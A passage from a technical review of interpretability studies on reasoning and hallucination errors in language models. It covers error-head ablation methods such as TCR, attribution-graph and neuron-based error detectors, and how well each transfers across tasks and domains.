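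The changes to individual answers follow the same pattern. Yu and colleagues grouped the model's "No" answers by whether it could answer the original question and how confident it was. On GSM8K, the tuning corrected 63% to 72% of the wrong "No" answers, depending on the group, but made 52% to 63% of the right ones wrong. On MuSiQue, it corrected 14% to 39% of the wrong answers and made at most 14% of the right ones wrong.

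In all 20 combinations of four models and five datasets, tuning the selected heads made the model accept more correct proposals than before, and more than tuning randomly chosen heads did. The selected heads therefore influence the preference for "No" on datasets other than HotpotQA. But accuracy rose by only about 1 point on average, and tuning random heads gave higher accuracy in 10 of the 20 cases.

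Yu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the F1 score, which rose in every case. F1 combines the share of "Yes" answers that are right with the share of correct proposals accepted, so correct "No" answers don't count towards it. On a balanced dataset, a model that always answers "Yes" gets an F1 score of 0.67 with an accuracy of 50%. The tuned models scored between 0.59 and 0.68 on the two mathematics datasets, so the improvement there is poor evidence of better judgement.

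The shift towards "Yes" also appeared in other prompt formats. Yu and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with two reworded instructions, and with the answers changed to "True"/"False" or "Correct"/"Wrong". F1 rose in all 12 comparisons, but accuracy rose in only six. With four solved examples in the prompt, all four models still accepted more correct proposals after tuning, though the examples alone had greatly reduced the bias on GSM8K.

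A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025), found that the bias depends heavily on the answer format. Models showed a weaker preference for the negative answer when they chose between two statements than when they answered the same questions with "Yes" or "No". The preference usually weakened even when the options were just "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", except in Mistral. The bias was strongest when the model lacked the knowledge to answer, and supplying the relevant facts reduced it.

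Song and colleagues also measured the negative attention score in newer versions of Llama and Qwen. Asking a model to reason step by step increased the bias in most cases but modestly lowered the average score. The score may therefore identify heads that contribute to the bias but may not reliably measure how biased a model is on a given prompt.

### A feature shared by the prompts

In both early studies, the error came from a part of the prompt that every dataset shared. Halawi and colleagues always placed labelled examples before the question, and Yu and colleagues always offered two answers, one positive and one negative. A head that attends to those labels or answers can influence the output whether the question is about a film or a sum. Although the datasets covered many subjects, their prompts were very similar in the parts these heads attend to.

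If this explanation is right, altering the heads should help less when the feature is absent or no longer misleading. The results with half the labels wrong fit this, since copying a label was then often correct. Yu and colleagues also gave their tuned models the original open-ended questions from MuSiQue, GSM8K and AR-LSAT. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.8 points in any model. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct solved 32.9% of the GSM8K problems before tuning and 32.5% after it, so the tuning had changed how readily the model confirmed an answer without changing its ability to calculate one.

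How the researchers chose the heads also limits what the results can show. Both early studies ranked heads by how strongly they attended to particular words, which works only when the experimenter already suspects that those words cause the error. A model that fails to carry a digit, or draws a conclusion that does not follow, may still attend to all the right words, and these attention scores would then miss the fault. Jiao and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence because they ranked susceptible heads by their effect on the model's preference between two rules. But the errors in that study also began with a wrong example in the prompt. None of these experiments shows that mistakes in calculation or inference on different datasets have a common cause.

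## Transfer across counting, arithmetic and coding tasks

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether heads blamed for calculation errors on some tasks also cause errors on others. They selected error heads on five tasks, built a method to switch them off during generation, and tested it on two other tasks. Accuracy on the new tasks usually rose, mostly by a few percentage points.

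### Seven tasks and their typical errors

All seven tasks repeat an easy step many times, and models fail more often as the number of steps grows. Li and colleagues generated the problems with random names and numbers, and included solved examples in the prompt so that the models would write their solutions in a standard format. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B without its long reasoning mode, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini.

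For each task, they listed five to nine types of error and called a type "key" if it accounted for at least 30% of the errors. The table gives the key errors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long versions of the tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Key errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Track a coin through 50 actions by named people | Recalls the wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiplication | Multiply a 3-digit number by a 6-digit one | Skips a digit, or shifts a partial result wrongly | 96.3% |
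| Last letters | Join the last letters of 10 words | Adds a letter wrongly | 52.1% |
| Folder depth | Follow 30 folder commands through a short program | Recalls the wrong command, or miscalculates the depth | 56.4% |
| Sums | Add and subtract 50 numbers in order | Recalls the wrong operation | 76.3% |
| Object counting | Add up the items in 30 sentences | Recalls the wrong name | 96.2% |
| Homework times | Run a program that counts how many of 20 students were working at a given time | Recalls the wrong time, or misjudges whether it is in range | 100% |

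Object counting and homework times were the held-out tasks. In every task except last letters, the key errors included taking the wrong item from the problem, usually because the model lost track of its position in a list. The tasks therefore differed more in subject than in the errors models made on them. The errors were less similar across tasks for LLaMA3-8B, whose key errors were misreporting the coin's final state, miscalculating the folder depth and misjudging whether a time was in range.

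### Four groups of heads

Li and colleagues then compared right and wrong predictions at the positions where key errors occur, such as where the next name goes in a coin-flip solution. They used ten right and ten wrong predictions for each error type and found that larger samples gave similar results. Their most detailed analysis covers the coin-flip task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 784 attention heads.

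Answer-writing heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, put the answer into the residual stream. Li and colleagues found them with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into probabilities to the stream at an earlier layer. If $h$ is the stream just after a layer's attention block, $a$ is the output of one head in that block, and $q(t \mid h)$ is the probability that the lens gives to the predicted token $t$, the head's score is

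$$s(a) = \frac{q(t \mid h) - q(t \mid h - a)}{q(t \mid h)}$$

A score of 0.8 means that the token would lose 80% of its probability at that layer without the head. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. When the model was wrong, two of these heads strongly promoted both the wrong token, which ranked between second and third on average, and the right one, which ranked between fourth and fifth. The error therefore seemed to come from earlier heads, which supply information to the heads that write the answer.

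To find those earlier heads, Li and colleagues ablated each head at every token position. They sorted the heads with large effects into three groups:

- **Basic heads** support any prediction, right or wrong, like head C in the invented subtraction example.
- **Correct-processing heads** support right predictions.
- **Erroneous-processing heads** support wrong predictions. These are error heads.

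The last two groups had almost no heads in common. Removing any one of four error heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. The heads that then supported the corrected predictions were nearly the same as those behind ordinary right answers, with 93.3% of the top 15 in common. Li and colleagues conclude that the model often has a working route to the right answer, but the error heads suppress it.

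They also removed single error heads, a different one for each error type, on new samples of 100 wrong and 300 right predictions from the coin-flip and multiplication tasks. Many of the wrong predictions became right, and most of the right ones stayed right.

### Choosing a head for each error

No single head was implicated in every type of error, so Li and colleagues made a shortlist of candidate heads for each model. They located the error heads for every key error type in the first five tasks, then greedily selected heads implicated in as many of those types as possible until the list covered them all. The shortlists had 8 heads for Qwen2.5-7B, 9 each for Phi-3 and Qwen3-8B, and 10 for LLaMA3-8B.

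They next trained a selector, a model with 0.5 billion parameters that reads the text so far and predicts which candidates would correct the next token if removed. Its training data came from about 20,000 problems per task. The full method, Test-time Correction of Reasoning (TCR), works as follows:

1. At each token, TCR calculates the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_t p(t)\log p(t)$, which is high when the model is uncertain.
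2. If the entropy is above 0.3, the selector picks the three most promising candidates. With two plausible tokens and natural logarithms, this happens when the likelier one has a probability below about 91%.
3. TCR removes the three heads one at a time, and the most common resulting token becomes the next token.

The selector's accuracy is the share of errors for which the one head it picks would restore the right token. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 errors from the five familiar tasks and 200 from the two held-out tasks, and compared it with picking a candidate head at random.

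| Model | Familiar tasks, random candidate | Familiar tasks, selector | Held-out tasks, random candidate | Held-out tasks, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 79.6% | 32.2% | 53.4% |
| Phi-3 | 20.8% | 75.2% | 25.8% | 58.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 23.6% | 80.8% | 27.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.0% | 87.2% | 19.1% | 82.2% |

The figures for familiar tasks are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues discarded the few errors that no candidate could correct. On the held-out tasks, the selector did much better than chance in three models but lost most of its advantage in LLaMA3-8B.

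The random column shows that an average candidate corrected 32.2% of the held-out errors in Qwen2.5-7B, so on average two or three of the eight candidates would have corrected a given error. This is evidence that the candidates affect errors on new tasks even without a well-trained selector. But one fixed head might do as well as the selector on those tasks, since the best candidate must correct at least as many errors as the average one. Comparing the selector only with random choice cannot rule this out.

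### Accuracy on the two held-out tasks

A long solution may contain several errors, and the method must detect each one, so correcting one token does not always correct the final answer. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the accuracy of complete solutions, averaged over three random seeds. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a new set of ten candidates.

| Model | Object counting, before | Object counting, with TCR | Homework times, before | Homework times, with TCR |
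|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0% | 56.0% | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| Phi-3 | 30.9% | 45.0% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 68.8% | 67.8% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 88.1% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.7% | 54.1% | 72.4% | 75.8% |

Nine of the ten results were gains, and the one loss was on object counting in LLaMA3-8B, the model whose selector transferred worst. In the four main models, accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points on the familiar tasks and 4.2 points on the held-out ones, so most of the benefit carried over to the held-out tasks.

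Each task had only about 100 test problems, so the individual results are imprecise. Treating the two runs as independent samples of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 27 points for Phi-3's gain on object counting, and the intervals for the other nine results all include zero. A paired analysis would probably narrow the intervals, but it requires the results for each problem. The consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. If gains and losses were equally likely and the results were independent, nine or more gains out of ten would occur about 1% of the time. The results are not fully independent, however, because the models and problems are related.

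Other methods trained on the same five tasks transferred less well. LOFIT, which learns fixed changes to the outputs of selected heads, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the held-out tasks from 46.6% to 47.1%, while TCR raised it to 51.0%. In Phi-3, LOFIT lowered the average from 51.5% to 50.9%, while TCR raised it to 60.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B directly on the right tokens left its accuracy on object counting at 52.0% and lowered its accuracy on homework times to 39.8%. So not all training on these errors produces gains like TCR's on new tasks. However, DoLa, a general decoding method that contrasts the predictions of late and early layers, beat TCR in two of the ten held-out comparisons without using error heads.

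The accuracies also reflect the errors TCR fixes and any it introduces. TCR can introduce errors because it intervenes wherever the model is uncertain, including at tokens the model would have predicted correctly.

### Results with an oracle

Li and colleagues also ran a version called TCR-gold, which replaces the entropy test with an oracle that identifies exactly where the model is about to make an error. No deployed system would have this information. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four models with results from both versions.

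| Model | Object counting, TCR | Object counting, oracle | Homework times, TCR | Homework times, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0 | +24.0 | +4.9 | +13.4 |
| Phi-3 | +14.1 | +14.1 | +4.0 | +10.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | −1.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +6.4 | +16.0 | +3.4 | +4.8 |

Although the ordinary results better reflect what a user would gain, the oracle results are better evidence about the heads. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, removing candidate heads helped with object counting when the method was given the correct place to intervene.

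The entropy test explains part of the difference. At the errors that Li and colleagues examined in Qwen2.5-7B, entropy averaged 0.192 for object counting and 0.073 for homework times, well below the 0.3 threshold for intervening. Since entropy cannot be negative, an average of 0.073 means that at most about a quarter of those errors could have triggered an intervention. In Phi-3, where TCR matched the oracle on object counting, the averages were 0.385 and 0.412. For object counting in Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.017, so few of the examined errors can have triggered an intervention. The model's gain of 3.1 points probably came from other errors or from chance.

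LLaMA3-8B solved none of the multiplication problems before the intervention and none even with the oracle, although multiplication was one of the tasks used to choose the candidates.

### Is it the same fault in each task?

Li and colleagues interpret the selector's success on new tasks as a sign of a shared internal error mechanism. The results show that removing some heads can correct errors on tasks that were not used to choose them, but it is less certain that those errors have the same cause.

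The overlap among the five familiar tasks is weak evidence of transfer, because the greedy procedure selected heads that recur. It also omitted some strong error heads. In their test on new samples, Li and colleagues removed one head to correct wrong names in the coin-flip task and another to correct wrong shifts in multiplication, and neither is among Qwen2.5-7B's eight candidates. The shortlist therefore covers error heads that tasks share but misses some that are specific to particular tasks.

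The candidates can also have different roles in different tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, head 3 in the first layer and head 11 in the fourth layer are both on the shortlist because removing them corrects some key error. But both are among the basic heads for the coin-flip task, where removing them ruins right and wrong predictions alike. Li and colleagues used head 11 to correct skipped digits in multiplication. Labelling it an error head would therefore be useful for multiplication but harmful for coin flips, which is a good reason to choose the head separately for each context.

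All eight of Qwen2.5-7B's candidate heads are in the first four layers, and five are in the first. The damage from removing heads this early can vary greatly from one head to the next. In a small uncontrolled test, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed three randomly chosen early heads from a 7B model, one at a time. Two of the removals changed accuracy on GSM8K by less than 2 points, and the third lowered it by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from so few heads and recommends comparing a suspect head with 10 to 20 random ones from similar layers.

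Li and colleagues did not compare removing shortlisted heads with removing other early heads. Their random baseline draws only from the shortlist, so it shows that the selector chooses well among the candidates but not that the candidates are better than other early heads. The missing comparison could matter because errors tend to occur where the model gives two tokens similar probabilities, and a small disturbance may be enough to switch its choice. They did test a simpler disturbance, ruling out the model's first choice and sampling another token. This helped slightly on coin flips but lowered accuracy considerably on multiplication and folder depth. An arbitrary change of token is therefore unlikely to be enough, but the test does not show whether removing other heads would work as well.

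*When Context Changes* (2026) did include the missing control, but for a different error, in which a model gives an outdated value after the prompt has replaced it with a new one. In Pythia-160M, removing the heads that promote old values corrected 38.4% of held-out errors, compared with 8.7% for random sets of heads from the same layers. The benefit of removing error heads can therefore be much more than a side effect of disturbing the model, at least in a small model and for one kind of mistake.

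### Losing one's place in a list

The candidate components may interfere mainly with finding the next item, a narrower shared mechanism that would fit the evidence better. Nearly all the tasks, including object counting, require this step, and it needs no arithmetic. The standard solution layout makes the tasks even more alike, because every solution names an item, updates a running result and moves on to the next.

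Other work supports the idea that this step is separate from calculation. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), two models counted items in a long text by writing each one down. Removing the heads that look up the next item raised the rate of failed lookups by 60 percentage points in a Qwen model and 80 in a Gemma model. Removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 10 and 6.7 points. The experiment shows that a limited set of heads can control the step at which many of the errors in the seven tasks occur, but it does not identify heads that cause errors, because the heads it removed support right answers.

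The same weakness appears in much longer calculations. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had models carry out MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short code through many steps that depend on earlier ones. One model kept track of the state and another did the arithmetic. Most failed runs failed because the first model mixed up its stored values or skipped or repeated a step, while arithmetic errors were rare. The study did not examine the models' internals, so it is unknown whether heads like those Li and colleagues shortlisted caused these errors.

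Separating the held-out errors by type could test the narrower explanation with the existing candidates. If the candidates correct wrong names in object counting but not wrong additions, the shared fault is in recall. Wrong names account for 96.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on that task, so the present results mostly concern recall.

### Errors in the calculation itself

Calculation mistakes often come from components other than attention heads. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model's only mistake was one wrong plus or minus sign. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 4×4 matrix determinants and integration by parts. In both tasks, late MLP blocks contributed most to the sign. Zeroing individual attention heads had little effect, lowering the sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits.

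They then tried to correct the errors by subtracting a "minus" direction from the residual stream at the same late layers for both tasks. The table shows how often this changed a minus sign at the strongest setting.

| Model | Wrong solutions, determinants | Wrong solutions, integration | Right solutions, determinants | Right solutions, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
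| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs in wrong solutions, so the effect is specific to the minus direction. But the intervention usually removed correct minus signs at least as readily as incorrect ones. The layers appear in both tasks because they write signs, whether right or wrong. Integration in Qwen-2.5-72B was the only case where the intervention clearly repaired errors without breaking anything correct, and the same model lost 42% of its correct minus signs on determinants. Testing only wrong solutions would have wrongly suggested that a cause of errors transferred between algebra and calculus.

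Even some counting errors have little to do with attention. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five small models on counting words in a list. The models failed when the words were identical, although they spread their attention over the list almost equally whether the words were identical or not. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) traced counting errors to the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The model's internal activity contained the right count, but in a form that the matrix's rows for the digits could not decode. In Qwen3-8B, adjusting nine of those rows gave accuracies of 60.7% to 100% on counting objects, counting characters, addition and finding the length of a list, when the model could answer only with a digit. The same type of fault occurred in several tasks, and a search limited to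 attention heads would have missed it.

These models had to give the count at once, whereas Li and colleagues' models wrote out a running total when counting objects. A running total gives a model more chances to lose its place but fewer occasions to count internally. Errors on two counting datasets may therefore come from different components, depending on whether the model shows its working.

### Ordinary benchmarks

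Li and colleagues ran one test on problems closer to ordinary use, using Big-GSM, a harder variant of GSM8K whose word problems require more steps. With the selector trained on the original five tasks and no further adjustment, TCR raised accuracy from 52.7% to 54.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 53.9% in Phi-3. The reported variation was about half a point for Qwen2.5-7B but up to 1.3 points for Phi-3, nearly as large as the gain. TCR appears to do little harm on these problems, but it corrects few errors. Without an oracle version of the experiment, it is unclear whether the entropy test missed the errors or the candidates had little to do with them.

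They also tried the idea on DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to check and revise its own reasoning. Removing one head when entropy was high raised average accuracy on coin flips, sums and object counting from 43.6% to 47.6%, and shortened the answers by 13.6%. They chose the best head separately for each task, using ten errors, and it was different for each one. The result therefore shows that error heads exist in such a model, but not that they transfer between tasks.

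Models can also fail word problems by choosing the wrong operation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) studied problems with an irrelevant clause that misleads the model. Doubling the output of heads that work against the wrong plan fixed about half of the failures. Heads that attribution scores suggested were promoting the wrong plan were poor targets for removal, because ablating them did seven to eight times as much damage on problems without the clause. Doubling their output instead fixed a third of the failures.

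The clearest transfer between ordinary benchmarks comes from strengthening heads in this way. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) told models to answer mathematics problems briefly, without explanation, and compared each head's activity before right and wrong answers. They then shifted a few heads towards the activity that preceded right answers. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 16 points on average across three models, and the same adjustments helped on GSM-Plus and HARP, which they had not used to fit the adjustments. The adjusted models often began with "To" and wrote a short derivation instead of stating a number. The heads seem to influence whether the model shows its working, so the transfer is weak evidence about what causes errors once the model is already reasoning step by step.

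No independent team appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on candidate heads. The original tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and all except Big-GSM used generated problems with a fixed layout.

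## What error detectors show about transfer across domains

Li and colleagues corrected some errors on new tasks by removing heads they had chosen on other tasks. The main evidence against such transfer comes from error detectors, which are classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer or a reasoning step is wrong. Unlike removing heads, using a detector doesn't change that activity. If a detector trained on one domain fails on another, the errors differ in some way inside the model. They may still have the same cause, because a detector can use anything that accompanies them.

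Most of these studies score detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong case above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Attribution graphs of reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) to predict whether each step of a written solution was right. They replaced every MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, then built an attribution graph for each step. The graph's nodes are the tokens of the text, the active transcoder features and the most likely next tokens, and each connection shows how much one node contributed to another. They kept the parts of the graph that most influenced the output and summarised them in statistics, such as the number of active features,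 their spread across the layers, and how densely the graph was connected. A classifier made of decision trees used these statistics to make the prediction.

They tested it on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. They discarded everything after the first wrong step of each solution. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
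|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Nothing (best score from the output logits) | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The detector trained on arithmetic did little better than guessing on GSM8K, although both involve sums. The detector trained on Boolean problems partly transferred to arithmetic, but a score computed from the output logits, which needs no training, did better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave distinct patterns in the graph.

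Training on all three datasets recovered most of the loss on arithmetic and GSM8K, but not on Boolean expressions. This recovery does not show transfer, because the training data included errors from every test dataset. The classifier could have learned a separate rule for each dataset, just as the circuit that Rai and colleagues found on pooled data combined two separate circuits.

The Boolean results are also imprecise. Only 0.2% of the 126,624 Boolean steps were wrong, and a fifth of the steps were used for testing, so the test set had about 50 errors. That gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.04. The results also depended on the classifier. With a random forest, which is based on decision trees, the AUROC for training and testing on Boolean expressions fell from 0.759 to 0.617, almost exactly the score of the detector trained on arithmetic.

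A more serious limit on what the table shows about causes is that the statistics do not identify individual features. If the same faulty feature caused errors in arithmetic and in word problems, the classifier could not identify it. It might learn that an unusually large number of active features signals an error in arithmetic, then fail on GSM8K because sentences normally activate more features than sums do. Researchers could check this by expressing each statistic relative to its average on the same dataset.

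The detector may not need a graph of the mistaken step to predict the error. Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the step being judged. On GSM8K, these earlier graphs predicted errors just as accurately as the later ones, with an AUROC of 0.703. A detector could achieve that by picking up signs that the next step is hard. On arithmetic, the earlier graphs scored 0.860 and the later ones 0.925, so the completed step added information.

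Other work suggests that graph statistics can be more consistent when the tasks are alike. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong answers on three datasets of questions that require combining several retrieved passages. On all three, the graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, with influence less concentrated in a few nodes. However, the researchers trained a separate detector for each dataset and did not test one dataset's detector on another.

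### Two repairs by changing a feature

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to correct an error. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7. CRV flagged this step. In the graph, a last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication was very active. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147.

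In a second example, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 instead of −41. The researchers suspected that it had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1, so this time they amplified a multiplication feature, and the model then answered correctly.

Each repair concerns one expression, and the researchers don't report how often such changes fix errors or break correct steps across many cases. They also report no control with random features. The examples show that changing a feature can change a wrong step, but not that the graph statistics CRV uses to detect errors describe the causes of those errors. The opposite treatments also suggest that a fixed rule for multiplication features would be risky. Always suppressing them might prevent some premature multiplications but cause errors like the one in the second example.

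### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Detectors built on individual neurons can identify the units they use, which CRV's statistics cannot. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, by which they mean plausible but false answers. They asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$, they measured its contribution to the MLP block's output while the model wrote the answer:

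$$c_j = \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds, $m$ is the block's whole output, and the bars denote a vector's length. A logistic regression predicted errors from these contributions. Its training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, which makes most weights exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, fewer than 0.1% of the total, are the "H-neurons".

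The detectors worked on other factual questions. Across six models, they correctly classified 70% to 84% of TriviaQA answers and 66% to 76% of answers to biomedical questions. Detectors using random neurons correctly classified 53% to 67% of the biomedical answers. On questions about things that do not exist, the original detectors' accuracy was 72% to 97% in five models but only 43% in Llama-3.1-8B.

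Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tried more varied domains in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*. They trained similar detectors on six datasets in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every detector on every dataset. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap appeared in every model and ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives the averages over the five models.

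| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

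This is good evidence against using a detector from one domain in another without retesting it. It is weaker evidence that each subject has its own kind of error, because the datasets also differ in format. The general knowledge questions require a free-form answer, the financial news questions require one of three sentiment labels, and the moral and code questions have two possible answers. Only the legal and science datasets have the model choose among several written options, and detectors transfer best between these two. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science share a kind of structured reasoning, but the shared format could explain the result equally well.

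Some detectors did worse than guessing. In Nemotron-4B, the detector trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which is probably too low to be chance even with only 66 test answers. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that some neurons accompany errors in one domain and right answers in another. That could happen without any neuron causing errors. For example, the model might say "yes" too often when asked whether code is vulnerable, but usually be right when it says "yes" to a moral question. A neuron that promotes "yes" would then predict errors on code and right answers on moral questions. Scoring the detector separately on "yes" and "no" answers would test this explanation.

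### How a sparse detector chooses among similar neurons

The choice of neurons was unstable even within a single domain. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each detector with five random seeds, the Jaccard index between the selected sets averaged 0.467. For sets of equal size, about 64% of the neurons in one set would also be in the other. Two domains could therefore produce quite different lists of neurons even if the same neurons accompanied errors in both.

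The penalty on the weights helps to explain this. Suppose neurons A and B have the same activity on every trivia question, and the detector needs a total weight of 2 on them. The penalty is the same whether the weight is all on A, all on B, or split evenly, so the choice is arbitrary. (A penalty on squared weights would be lower for the even split, since 1² + 1² is less than 2².) In a real model the two neurons differ slightly, and chance details of the training data determine which one gets the weight. If the weight goes to A, and only B still accompanies errors on legal questions, the detector will fail there even though a usable signal was available.

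Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that such groups are common. Their detector selected a total of 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B across three sets of factual questions, and 19 of these had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it had not selected. When they resampled the training data, the sets of selected neurons had average Jaccard indices of 0.45 to 0.69. When they used a penalty on squared weights, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

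Detectors could also transfer without sharing neurons. The detector trained on NQ-Open, a set of web questions, shared no neurons with the one trained on the biomedical set BioASQ, yet it scored 0.809 on BioASQ. The BioASQ detector scored 0.646 on NQ-Open. Low overlap between selected neurons is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms.

The NQ-Open detector would still need adjusting before anyone used it on biomedical questions. It ranked the answers well, but at its original cut-off its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers) was only 54%. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so it can be high despite this problem.

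Arbitrary selection probably does not explain all of the gap that Vaddi and Vaddi found. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions with short answers, and neurons that vary together on one such dataset may well vary together on another. Both the correlations among neurons and the signal itself may change between trivia and code.

### A detector that transfers better

If the signal is still there in a new domain, a better detector should find it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares three detectors that use the same activity. The simplest is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer. The second uses only the stream's changes from layer to layer, which reduces the influence of wording but discards where the stream started. The third, which is new, combines these changes with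 two limited descriptions of the stream's location: which of 128 learned regions it falls in, and its direction at six layers.

The researchers trained each detector on one multiple-choice benchmark, tested it on others, and measured how often it rated the right option highest. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the combined detector averaged 75.2% on unseen reasoning benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for the probe and 63.2% for the detector that used changes alone. Across six training benchmarks, the combined detector beat the probe by 10 to 21 percentage points and the changes-only detector by 7 to 12.

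The model, training questions and test questions were the same in each comparison, so the gain must come from the detector's inputs and how it uses them. A poor score across domains can therefore reflect a poor choice of detector, and the same may be true of CRV and the neuron detectors. The combined detector is worth testing on the six domains that Vaddi and Vaddi used.

The improvement does not establish a common cause of errors, however. The researchers supplied every answer option, including the wrong ones, and recorded the model's activity while it processed each one. Their detector therefore identifies wrong answers rather than the fault that leads a model to produce them. All the reasoning benchmarks were also multiple-choice, so the experiment avoided the changes in format that complicate the six-domain study.

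### Prediction without repair

The ablation results for hallucination neurons suggest that a component can predict errors without causing them. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied the activity of their selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models, on 200 new questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points within a domain and 0.01 points across domains, neither distinguishable from zero. Vaddi and Vaddi still warn that suppressing neurons from the wrong domain could be counterproductive, but they base this on the detectors that scored below 0.5, not on the ablation, which found no such harm.

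Cavus and colleagues found that switching off nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They regard this as support for a causal role, but if the neurons mainly caused false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. The significance test also compared the ablation with the unaltered model, not with the random ablation, which differed by only 1 percentage point.

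Gao and colleagues had reported larger effects on compliance. Amplifying the neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's objections and comply with harmful requests. The neurons may therefore influence how readily a model goes along with a prompt. These tests did not measure whether suppressing the neurons makes answers to ordinary factual questions more accurate.

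Detectors that read the whole residual stream show the same gap. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe could predict errors, but steering the model along the probe's direction brought only modest gains, and replacing the activity destroyed accuracy. Choosing the solution with the lowest error score from several attempts worked no better than choosing at random, although the attempts often included a right one. This would be expected if the probe mostly detects how hard a problem is, because that is the same for every attempt. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that probes could detect correctness in six code models, but steering gave no dependable gain.

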